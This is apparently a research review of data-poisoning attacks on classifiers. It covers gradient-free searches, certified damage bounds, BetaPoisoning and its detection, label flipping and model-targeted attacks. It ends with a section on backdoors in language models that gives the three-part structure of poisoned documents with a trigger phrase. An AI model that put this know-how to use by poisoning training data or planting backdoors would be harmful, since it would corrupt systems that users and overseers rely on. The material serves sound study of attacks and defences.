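An attacker with no surrogate might try to search on the victim itself by submitting a candidate, waiting for the model to retrain and checking whether it got worse. This needs no gradient formula. In the least-squares example, the validation loss is 0.1111 at $x = 1$ and 0.1137 at $x = 1.01$, so the slope is about $(0.1137 - 0.1111)/0.01 = 0.26$, which agrees with the exact calculation.

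For an MNIST digit, query-only search needs one training run per pixel at each step. If the victim retrained once a week, the attacker would need about 15 years to take one step. Even on the attacker's own computer, this many runs would take a lot of computation, so Muñoz-González and colleagues understandably ruled out this approach in 2017.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, found two ways to cut the cost. One is to change all the numbers at once in a few random directions. If $h$ is the loss, $d$ the number of values to choose and $u_1, \dots, u_q$ are random directions of length 1, the estimated gradient is

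$$\hat g = \frac{d}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{h(x + \mu u_i) - h(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $\mu$ is a small step. This takes $q + 1$ evaluations of the loss instead of $d + 1$, but the estimate is noisier when $q$ is much smaller than $d$.

The other saving is to avoid retraining. Their program alternates between a small change to the poison that raises the loss and a small change to the model's parameters that lowers it. It can do this because their attacker maximises the same training loss that the victim minimises:

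$$\max_{x} \min_{\theta} \; g(x, \theta)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The shortcut of holding them fixed wouldn't work for the usual bilevel attack, which measures damage on separate validation data. With $\theta$ fixed, moving the poison doesn't change the validation loss, so the gradient would be zero.

In a test of the method on logistic regression, with 1,000 artificial examples of 100 features each, the attacker shifted 15% of the training examples, all by the same amount. Accuracy on test data fell from 94% to below 70%, about as far as with exact gradients. At the default settings, the method used five random directions for each of two gradients and ran for 50,000 iterations, which comes to at least 500,000 evaluations of the loss.

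This is impressive as optimisation, but it's a long way from an attack on an online service. In each query, the program chooses both the poison and the model's parameters, and gets back the training loss they produce. The program never sees the training data directly, but someone who has the data must calculate that loss. An ordinary service returns predictions from its own parameters, and its operator has no reason to reveal how well an outsider's parameters fit its private data. Liu and colleagues' convergence proof also requires a strongly convex training problem, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

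### Borrowing a pretrained model

Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker knows neither the victim's training data nor its architecture or parameters. The attacker still needs to know the task and the class labels, for example that a model distinguishes cats from dogs. Their method, BlackCard, also needs a pretrained model for a similar task, a target image $t$, and a base image $b$ from the class that the attacker wants the victim to assign to $t$.

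The program first makes a corrupted copy of the pretrained model by training it to give $t$ the label of $b$. It then looks for a poisoned image $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \left( |p(x) - 1| - \lVert f(x) - f(b) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the corrupted copy gives to the base label, and $f(x)$ is the list of features from the original pretrained model. The first term keeps the poison looking like $b$, so that a person will give it the base label. The second raises $p(x)$. The last two move the image's features away from those of the base image and towards those of the target. Feature collision uses only the first and last terms.

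Guo and Liu expect the attack to transfer if the victim's model extracts features at least as well as the attacker's. They therefore recommend that the attacker use a pretrained model that performs no better than the victim's, and they report results close to 100% even with a noticeably weaker one. Their explanation is informal and assumes that the two networks extract similar features. That assumption usually failed for feature collision when Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the victim a different architecture. BlackCard may do better, but those failures are a good reason to test it on a wide range of victims.

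A pretrained model can replace the victim's data because someone else has already collected similar data and trained on it. Guo and Liu list public models for recognising clothes, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces. If the victim also builds on a public model, the attacker may be able to download the same one and avoid much of the uncertainty about whether the attack will transfer. If there is no suitable model, Guo and Liu suggest training one on relevant data, so the attacker again needs a dataset.

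### What the search has to be given

A bilevel search needs several inputs before it can start. Supplying an input counts as studying the dataset only if a person must inspect the data to choose which classes, examples or features to exploit. Knowing that a victim classifies Android apps, for example, doesn't count.

| Input | Who supplies it | Does it take dataset study? |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | The attacker collects it, or uses a model that someone else trained on similar data | No, but the attacker must know what kind of data the victim uses |
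| Feature format | The victim chooses it, and the attacker must find it out | No, but it may take research into the victim's system |
| Goal | The attacker | Not for general damage. For a specific error, the attacker must name a class or target, which the task itself may suggest |
| Labels | The attacker, or whoever labels the victim's data | No. Random wrong labels were enough for general damage on MNIST |
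| Allowed changes | The attacker, within the limits of the application and the victim's checks | Sometimes. A range of pixel values needs none, but making poison look normal may require a look at normal examples |
| Starting point | The program can copy random examples | No, though several restarts help |
| Surrogate model | The attacker trains or downloads it | No, but it helps to know the victim's algorithm and regularisation |
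| Computing power | The attacker | No |

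## Why the same attack damages some datasets more than others

An attacker with all of these inputs can run the search on any dataset, but on some datasets the attack may do little harm. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four published attacks against linear classifiers on seven datasets. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, faced no defence, and could add three poisoning points for every 100 clean examples. The four attacks usually did about the same damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The increase in a linear SVM's error rate under the best attack ranged from 2.4 percentage points for MNIST 1s and 7s to 33.1 points for a collection of emails.

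When four different searches agree this closely, the differences in damage between datasets are more likely to come from the data than from the search. But only a calculated upper limit on the damage can rule out a better attack that all four missed.

### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such limits for victims that delete outliers and then train a linear SVM. Training minimises the total loss on the clean data and the poison together, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the total for any other model on the same data. Take some fixed model $\theta$ for comparison. The worst poison against it is the allowed example on which its loss is highest, repeated as often as the attacker's budget permits. This gives

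$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $n$ is the number of clean examples, $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoning points divided by $n$, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $F$ is the set of examples that get past the outlier filter. Because a loss is never negative, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most $U(\theta)$, whatever the attacker adds. An SVM uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so $U(\theta)$ also limits the share of clean examples the model misclassifies.

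Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid limit on the damage, and a program searches for the lowest limit. It finds the worst allowed example for the current model, adjusts the model to fit the clean data and that example together, and repeats. The examples it collects form an attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, no other search could find a much more damaging one.

The limit applies to the loss on the training data. To extend it to new inputs, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the dataset is large enough for training and test losses to be close, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that strongly affect the model.

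In the first experiments, the defender had an unrealistic advantage: the filter used the true average of each class and removed examples too far from it. With this defence, neither an SVM trained on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s nor one trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish exceeded 4% error, even when the attacker added 30 poisoning points for every 100 clean examples. The calculated limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. On both datasets, the attack reached the limit on the training loss, so a better search would not have helped. The claim that the search works on any dataset is therefore false for these victims.

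Film reviews were much easier to poison. An SVM trained on 25,000 IMDB reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones had an error rate of 12%. When the attacker added about 750 poisoned reviews, 3% of the original number, the error rate rose to 23%, even though the poison had to pass the same kind of filter. The worst case could be higher still, because this attack fell well short of the calculated limit. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, too many for the solver to find good whole-number word counts, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated fractional counts and rounded them at random.

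They attribute the difference to how tightly the filter constrains the attacker on each dataset. The averages for 1s and 7s are far apart compared with the distance a poisoning point can move before the filter removes it. The averages for favourable and unfavourable reviews are close together, and most words are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. An attacker can use thousands of these words to build a damaging review that is no further from its class average than a genuine one.

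However, the digits and photographs resisted the attack partly because the filter used the true class averages. A real defender has to estimate those averages from data that may already contain poison, so the attacker can shift the estimates and, with them, the filter. Against a filter built this way, 30 poisoning points per 100 clean examples raised the error rate to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. With five or fewer per 100, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were resilient.

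### Separation, spread and room to move

Suya and colleagues describe this kind of contrast with three quantities. A linear classifier with weights $w$ reduces each example to one number, $w^\top x$, and they measure everything on that scale:

$$\text{Sep} = \left| \mathbb{E}_{-}[w^\top x] - \mathbb{E}_{+}[w^\top x] \right|$$

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{p_- \text{Var}_{-}[w^\top x] + p_+ \text{Var}_{+}[w^\top x]}$$

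$$\text{Size} = \max_{C} w^\top x - \min_{C} w^\top x$$

Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes. Spread is the typical distance of an example from its own class average, with each class weighted by its share of the data, $p_-$ or $p_+$. Size is the width of $C$, the region in which the attacker may place poison. Suya and colleagues prove that the error is at most the clean model's loss plus a term that grows with $\varepsilon$ and Size. The clean loss tends to be low when the classes are compact and far apart.

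The toy spam filter shows how each quantity limits an attacker. Suppose its training set has 1,000 clean messages at each of the six original word counts. The mail system again accepts only counts from 0 to 9. The attacker can add 180 messages to these 6,000, so $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The filter now trains with the hinge loss.

The comparison model uses the score $0.5(x - 5)$. It has no loss on any clean message, because every score is at least 1 in the right direction. The worst allowed poison is a message with no suspicious words and the label "spam", which has a loss of 3.5. The limit is therefore $0.03 \times 3.5 = 0.105$. Messages with the same count get the same classification, so the error rate on clean messages must be a multiple of one sixth. The smallest nonzero rate, 0.167, is above the limit, so no attacker can cause a single error.

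Changing the data or the allowed region gives the attacker more scope:

| Situation | Legitimate / spam | Allowed counts | Lowest limit | Groups that could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 / 7, 8, 9 | 0–9 | 0.105 | none |
| Larger region | 1, 2, 3 / 7, 8, 9 | 0–20 | 0.255 | 1 of 6 |
| Larger region, more spread | 0, 2, 4 / 6, 8, 10 | 0–20 | 0.402 | 2 of 6 |
| Larger region, less separation | 3, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 | 0–20 | 0.542 | 3 of 6 |

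The damage may be smaller than these limits, but if training reaches the minimum of the loss, even a search that tried every possible set of 180 messages could not exceed them.

To compare real datasets, Suya and colleagues divide separation by spread and by the size of the region. Higher values of either ratio should mean less damage. These are their results for the linear SVM:

| Dataset | Error without poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size | Increase in error |
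|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 points |
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 6.92 | 0.24 | 2.7 points |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 9.65 | 0.33 | 3.2 points |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 4.44 | 0.14 | 6.6 points |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 points |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 points |
| Enron, borderline emails removed | 0.2% | 1.18 | 0.01 | 33.1 points |

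Poisoning did little damage on the dog-and-fish dataset in the 2017 experiments, but here it lowered accuracy by about eight points with a tenth as much poison. The earlier model was protected by a filter that used the true class averages. The model here had no filter, so the attacker faced fewer constraints on the poison.

Reducing the room doesn't always help as much. On the Enron emails, the same type of filter raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error rate from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filter left the ratio of separation to spread at 1.18. The two ratios can indicate which datasets are in danger, but Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can't be calculated from them.

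The ratios also depend on how the victim represents the data. Suya and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and ships through several pretrained networks of varying quality and trained a linear classifier on each network's features. Better networks separated the classes more clearly, and poison did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. The photographs were the same throughout, so the differences in vulnerability came from the features.

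The learning algorithm also affects how much damage an attack does. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the victim re-tune its regularisation on a small set of trusted data after each attack. The best regularisation became stronger as the amount of poison increased, which reduced the attack's effect. Experiments that keep regularisation fixed may therefore make a dataset look more vulnerable than it would be in practice.

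### How much poison a chosen model requires

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, started from the result an attacker might want. They asked how much poison it takes to make training end at a chosen set of parameters $w$. Training can stop there only if the pull of the clean data and the pull of the poison cancel:

$$g(\mu) + \varepsilon\, g(\nu) = 0$$

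Here $g(\mu)$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at $w$, and $g(\nu)$ is the average gradient on the poison.

In logistic regression, the poison's contribution has a limit. Let $t = y\,w^\top x$, which is positive when the model classifies an example correctly. The product of $w$ and that example's gradient is $-t/(1+e^t)$, and this never falls below about −0.278, wherever the attacker puts the example. Multiplying the equation above by $w$ therefore gives a threshold:

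$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left( \frac{\langle w, g(\mu) \rangle}{0.278},\; 0 \right)$$

Below $\tau$, no poison can produce the chosen model. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if the attacker can use unlimited features and labels, so any amount of poison is enough in principle. This is another reason the first toy filter, which used squared loss, was so easy to ruin.

Suppose a dataset has one feature, and $yx = 1$ for every clean example. A classifier with a positive weight gets everything right, and one with a negative weight gets everything wrong. The formula gives these thresholds for three negative weights:

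| Chosen weight | Poison needed, relative to clean data | Position of the poison ($yx$) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | −1.3 |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 |

All three models misclassify every clean example, but the last needs very little poison, provided the victim accepts points 128 times as far out as the genuine data. So even if one bad model has a high threshold, an equally bad one may have a lower threshold. The attacker's options again depend on the size of the allowed region.

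Lu and colleagues also compared poisoning with direct tampering, in which someone overwrites a model's parameters without touching the training data. One of their earlier poisoning attacks, with 3% poison, changed the parameters of a convolutional network by 74% of their original size, but accuracy on MNIST fell by only 1.1 points. Tampering that changed the parameters by 50% reduced accuracy by 25 points. Some models close to the clean one therefore perform very badly, but an attacker may not be able to produce them by poisoning the training data. Poor optimisation explains some of the gap between poisoning and tampering, since Lu and colleagues did more damage than earlier poisoning attacks by choosing better target models.

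### Groups and individual examples

A dataset that resists general damage can still contain groups that are easy to poison. In the second row of the toy table, at most one group of messages could be misclassified. That limit protects spam with 9 suspicious words, because any linear filter that lets it through also misclassifies at least two other groups. Spam with 7 suspicious words is next to the gap between the classes, and the limit doesn't protect it.

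Researchers call an attack on such a group a subpopulation attack. Suya and colleagues expect separation, spread and region size to affect these attacks too, along with the group's position relative to the boundary and the rest of the data. This is plausible, but their experiments measure only general damage.

Suya and colleagues also discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which other researchers proposed in 2022. According to the conjecture, if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular case correctly, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate a number of poisoning points proportional to $N/n$. In the same dataset, a case that takes 10 examples to learn could therefore withstand about a thousand times as much poison as one that takes 10,000. This would explain why unusual cases are vulnerable in an otherwise robust dataset. However, $n$ is usually unknown,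 and Suya and colleagues think the conjecture may be too pessimistic when attackers can only add points.

Results vary widely between individual images. Xu and colleagues tried to get 100 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts for each combination of photograph and target class. The average success rate was 79%, but every attempt succeeded for 59% of the combinations, while fewer than two in five succeeded for 17%.

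They also used the 2023 threshold to estimate how hard it is to attack a single image. They took the smallest change to the clean model's parameters that produces the chosen wrong label, and calculated the minimum poison needed to make that change. They report that this estimate helps predict which wrong class will be easiest to target. The attack might need less poison than estimated, because an attacker might reach a different model that makes the same mistake.

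### What researchers can now prove

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change training labels and wants one test example to get a particular class. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test example that class. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so they calculate a range that must contain it.

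The lower bound comes from dividing the training set into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the answers. This can't overestimate the total, because any classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for each part. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test example with the desired label, training a classifier, and counting the original labels that differ from its predictions.

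The method handled 15 datasets with between 1,335 and 80,136 training examples, in minutes per test example. Three of them are pairs of classes that a person could compare by eye:

| Classes | Training examples | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Desired result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 (2.9%) | 55% |
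| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (12.9%) | 98% |

These ranges prove very little about the typical example because their lower limits are all close to zero. The method does better for some examples. On a set of census records, the median lower limit was 0, but 5% of the test examples had lower limits above 500 label changes.

Judging by the upper limits, 4 and 0, the pair that looks least alike, is the easiest to attack. In one case, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier mistake a 0 for a 4. But the definition makes classes that are easily confused look robust. The classifier has to agree with every label after the changes, so the count of changes includes every training example it would have misclassified without an attack. If the best linear classifier already misclassified 1,000 of the pullovers and shirts, the count would start at around 1,000.

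Another problem, shown in the last column, is that the victim's training may not produce a suitable classifier even when one exists. For 4 and 0, changing the labels the method identified gave the desired result only 17% of the time.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the exact worst case instead of a range. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, and give it to a general-purpose solver. The solver finds increasingly strong attacks and ever lower limits on the possible damage until, given enough time, the strongest attack does as much damage as the limit allows.

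Proving which attack is best takes a great deal of computation, even for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues trained single-layer linear models on datasets of 80, 100 and 320 examples and allowed the solver an hour for each attack. On the set of 100, an artificial dataset called Halfmoons, it could prove which attack was best only for up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. For larger attacks, the solver gave only a valid limit on the damage. The proofs also cover only a single training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the training data. Steinhardt and colleagues could handle 13,007 images because the SVM's convex loss let them settle for a limit and check how close an attack came to it.

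### Do look-alike classes predict the damage?

In the seven datasets that Suya and colleagues compared, those with look-alike classes did not tend to suffer more from poisoning. With two classes, the error rate without poison measures how often the model confuses them. Its rank correlation with the increase in error from poisoning is −0.25, where 1 would mean that the most confusable datasets always suffer the most. Separation divided by region size tracks the damage more closely, with a rank correlation of −0.85, and theory predicts the negative sign. Seven datasets is a small sample, two of them are versions of the same emails, and this ratio puts the three most robust datasets in exactly the wrong order. But it clearly distinguishes datasets where error rises by three points from those where it rises by thirty.

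The two versions of the Enron data are the most direct evidence against the intuition. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, the ones a model is most likely to misclassify. The clean error rate fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, yet poisoning did slightly more damage.

The digit results partly support the intuition. Of the three pairs, the SVM confused 4s and 9s most often, and poison harmed that pair most. However, the SVM confused 1s and 7s four times as often as 6s and 9s, yet poison damaged those two pairs almost equally. Resemblance probably matters to the extent that it reduces the separation between classes, but a person can't tell by looking at the digits how much poison could harm the victim model.

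No comparable test of whole datasets exists for deep networks. But MetaPoison's success depended more on the individual image than on the pair of classes, and the measures that Xu and colleagues calculate for individual images are more informative than class names. Classes that look alike still help an attacker hide false labels from a reviewer.

Calculating any of these measures requires a clean model and usually the victim's data or a close substitute. The measures are therefore more useful to a defender, who can calculate them before an attack, than to an attacker, who could use the same data to run the search instead.

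## When a simple rule does as well as the search

An attacker who has the victim's data, or a close substitute, can run the search, but may not need to. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) compared bilevel optimisation with a rule for poisoning linear classifiers that needs much less computation. Biggio, who had led the 2012 work on support vector machines, and his colleagues concluded that bilevel optimisation isn't needed to poison linear classifiers.

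### Filling the densest part of a class

The BetaPoisoning method puts wrongly labelled examples where one class is most crowded. A linear classifier separates the classes with a straight boundary, which cannot fit a group of wrong labels in the middle of a class.

To find the crowded region, the program estimates the density of the target class, $y_t$, at any candidate point $x_p$:

$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_p - x_i\rVert^2}{h}\right)$$

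Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the attacker's own examples of that class, and $h$ is the average distance between pairs of them. An example adds nearly 1 to the sum if it is close to the candidate and almost nothing if it is far away.

In the toy spam filter, the legitimate messages contain 1, 2 and 3 suspicious words, so $h$ is 4/3. The density is 0.65 at 2 words and 0.51 at 1 or 3, and the rule therefore adds messages with 2 words and the label "spam". If the mail system accepts counts from 0 to 9, a search would put them at 0 instead. With the original squared loss, the two choices compare like this:

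| Messages added | Boundary, poison at 2 | Errors | Boundary, poison at 0 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3 | −4.9 | 3 |

The rule picks a worse position, but one extra message makes up for it. Cinà and colleagues show the same contrast with two clusters of points in a plane, where the bilevel search again picks a far corner and their rule picks the middle of a class, a choice they call counter-intuitive.

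For images, the program works as follows:

1. Pick the target class and the false label at random.
2. Draw a few of the attacker's own images of the target class.
3. Blend them, starting with random weights between 0 and 1.
4. Project the blend back into the allowed range of pixel values.
5. Use the gradient of the density to adjust the weights, and blend again.
6. Stop when the density hardly changes, and attach the false label.

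Blending keeps the optimisation problem small. Fifteen weights were enough for a digit with 784 pixels, and 30 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 colour values. The problem isn't bilevel, because the program never trains a model. It also never uses the victim's training set.

### Four pairs of classes

Cinà and colleagues tested the rule on two of the digit pairs from the 2012 paper, 4 versus 0 and 9 versus 8. From CIFAR-10 they chose frogs versus ships and horses versus ships because clean classifiers told these pairs apart most accurately, whereas someone looking for similar classes would not have chosen either pair.

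BetaPoisoning reportedly reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularisation. The bilevel attacks had the victim's training set, while BetaPoisoning had only a surrogate, though a generous one. For the digits, the attacker had 1,000 images from the same collection, and the victim trained on 400. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker can do without the victim's own examples, but not how different from them the surrogate can be.

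The difference in running time was large. These are the times for making enough poison to fill 20% of the training set, with the stronger of two regularisation settings:

| Victim | Classes | Bilevel search | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4 and 0 | 123 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 9 and 8 | 132 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine | Frog and ship | 116 seconds | 7 seconds |
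| Logistic regression | 4 and 0 | 261 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression | Frog and ship | 16,851 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Logistic regression | Horse and ship | 17,789 seconds | 7 seconds |

Even the slowest search took less than five hours, which a determined attacker could easily spare. The rule saves that time, but it helps the attacker more by requiring no knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm beyond the fact that it is linear. The rule also worked in two further tests, each using three digits that Cinà and colleagues drew at random.

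The rule depends on the victim model being linear, since a more flexible model can bend its boundary around a cluster of mislabeled points. Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear models to later work. Kara and colleagues tried the attack on both kinds of model in 2022. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025), they showed that it was effective on linear ones.

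### Detecting the cluster

The rule's poison is also easy to recognise. Gulciftci and Gursoy noticed that the poisoning points lie close together and near the average of the class they are meant to disrupt. In the toy filter, a poisoning message labelled spam has 2 suspicious words, which is exactly the average for legitimate mail, while the nearest genuine spam has 5 more.

They built four detectors around these two signs and tested them on MNIST 4s and 6s and on CIFAR-10 airplanes and ships:

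| Detector flags an example if | Poison caught, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | Flagged examples that were poison, MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| It is unusually close to its neighbours | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| It is within a set distance of the other class's average | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| It belongs to the cluster nearest the other class's average | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% |
| Its near neighbours mostly have a different label from a wider circle of neighbours | 100% / 98% | 55% / 62% |

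On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the first three detectors still classified more than 99% of examples correctly.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Gulciftci and Gursoy compared them at their most accurate settings, which a defender would have to find without knowing which examples were poison. They also used a poisoning rate of 20%. By default, the neighbour-based detectors use the nearest tenth of the dataset as a point's neighbours, so at that rate a poisoning point's neighbours can all be other poisoning points. At a rate of 2%, most of them would have to be genuine. The attacker also did not try to spread the poisoning points out, which Gulciftci and Gursoy leave to future work.

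### Random wrong labels

An even simpler attack picks examples at random and gives them random wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* measured what this costs a victim with 8,000 training images:

| Victim | Points of accuracy lost on MNIST, 5% / 20% flipped | Points lost on Fashion-MNIST, 5% / 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.4 / 7.1 | 1.9 / 5.0 |
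| Linear SVM | 2.8 / 5.0 | 5.2 / 6.0 |
| Random forest | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

The attacker doesn't need to study the dataset or run a search, but the attack is weak. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the linear models lost only 5 to 7 points, and the random forest lost almost nothing. The figures come from a single random seed, so the small differences between them mean little.

Cinà and colleagues suggest that random flips are weak because some of the chosen examples lie in sparse regions, where a wrong label may do little harm. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a more careful method, which treats the choice of labels as a bilevel problem and solves it greedily. The program tries each possible flip, retrains the model each time, keeps the flip that causes the highest validation error, and repeats. Choosing ten labels out of 100 this way takes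 955 training runs, far fewer than trying every combination. The program may not find the best ten, because it never undoes an earlier flip. Goldblum and colleagues cite work from 2011 in which carefully chosen flips harmed even support vector machines trained to be robust.

### Where optimisation clearly wins

The best evidence for optimisation comes from a method that doesn't follow the gradient of the damage at all. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, first choose a target model, $\theta_p$, that makes the errors the attacker wants. The program then adds one point at a time. It trains the current model, $\theta_t$, on the clean data and the poison so far, and looks for the allowed example with the largest gap in loss between the two models:

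$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{x,\,y} \; \ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)$$

The attacker adds examples that the current model fits badly and the target model fits well, which moves training towards the target. Suya and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with suitable regularisation, an attacker who can keep adding examples can bring the trained model as close to the target as they like. In this setting, the attacker knows the training data and the whole training process.

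They compared the method with earlier attacks using a linear SVM trained on 13,007 MNIST 1s and 7s, the pair that resisted poisoning well in the comparison of seven datasets. Without poison, the SVM's error rate was 1.1%.

| Attack | 5 poisoning points per 100 clean | 15 per 100 | 30 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel gradient search | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues | 3.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
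| Model-targeted attack | 3.8% | 11.4% | 15.7% |

The gradient search may be more effective than this table shows. It was so slow on the full dataset that Suya and colleagues added 100 copies of each point it found, and it still took three days. At the highest poisoning rate, the poison contained only about 39 different images.

The model-targeted attack also relies partly on a simple rule, because its target models come from label flipping. A program takes the training examples that the clean model fits worst, flips their labels and adds many copies of them. Used as an attack, this rule needed 6,510 points to raise the SVM's error to about 5%, and 10,825 to raise it to about 15%. The optimised attack needed 1,737 and 6,192 points when it targeted the models that label flipping had produced.

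Against particular groups of people in a set of census records, random flips did nearly as well as optimisation. Suya and colleagues used a clustering program to divide the records into 20 groups, and picked three in which the clean model correctly identified every low-income person. The aim was to make the model classify them as high-income. With the same number of points, random flips within the group did this:

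| Victim | Accuracy on the three groups after random flips | After the optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 31.4%, 2.8%, 15.5% | 0% on all three |
| Logistic regression | 15.9%, 14.0%, 19.1% | 0% on all three |

Suya and colleagues give two reasons why flipping labels did so well. The members of a small group resemble each other, so a wrong label on one affects the rest. Also, 53 of the 57 features in the census data are yes-or-no values, which leaves the optimiser little to adjust. The optimiser had far more to adjust in the digit data, and much more to gain by doing so.

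The advantage did not carry over easily to neural networks. When Suya and colleagues applied their method directly to a small network, accuracy on the targeted digit fell by less than two percentage points, even with more than half as much poisoned data as clean data. Random flips were also unreliable, since repeated runs at the same poisoning rate gave very different error rates.

### Fixed triggers

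A backdoor can work without any search. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* also tested one that adds a white square, three pixels wide, to the bottom right corner of randomly chosen training images and relabels them as class 0. With 5% of the training images altered, the classifiers assigned 97% to 100% of test images with the square to class 0, across all the datasets and classifiers tested. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

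The toy filter shows why this is so much easier than raising the error rate. Suppose the filter also has a weight $v$ for a code word that never appears in ordinary mail:

$$\text{score} = wx + b + vz$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the message contains the code word and 0 otherwise. The attacker sends one spam message with 8 suspicious words and the code word, and gets it labelled "legitimate". Every clean message has $z = 0$, so none of them affects $v$. Training leaves $w$ and $b$ unchanged and sets $v$ to about −1.93, which fits the poisoned message perfectly. The filter now lets through all three kinds of spam in the training set if they contain the code word, and makes no errors on messages without it. If the victim had 1,000 copies of each clean message, one poisoned message would still produce exactly the same filter.

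Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in large language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document had three parts:

1. Up to 1,000 characters from the start of a public document.
2. A fixed trigger phrase.
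3. Between 400 and 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words).

The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents scattered through the training data, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate was a poor predictor of success.

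Souly and colleagues measured attack success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text was noticeably degraded when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and the successful attacks raised it by more than 200.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They also found it when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A language model is much more complicated than the toy filter, so the analogy explains only part of this. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data.

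These results are strong evidence that some attackers don't need to study the dataset. Nobody tailored the documents to the rest of the training data, and the gibberish was random. The attacker only needs a trigger that ordinary text is unlikely to contain. But the attack used no surrogate model, gradient or search, so the results aren't evidence that bilevel optimisation removes the need for study. They also concern backdoors, where a rare trigger avoids competing with the clean data. An attacker who wants errors on ordinary inputs has to overcome that data.

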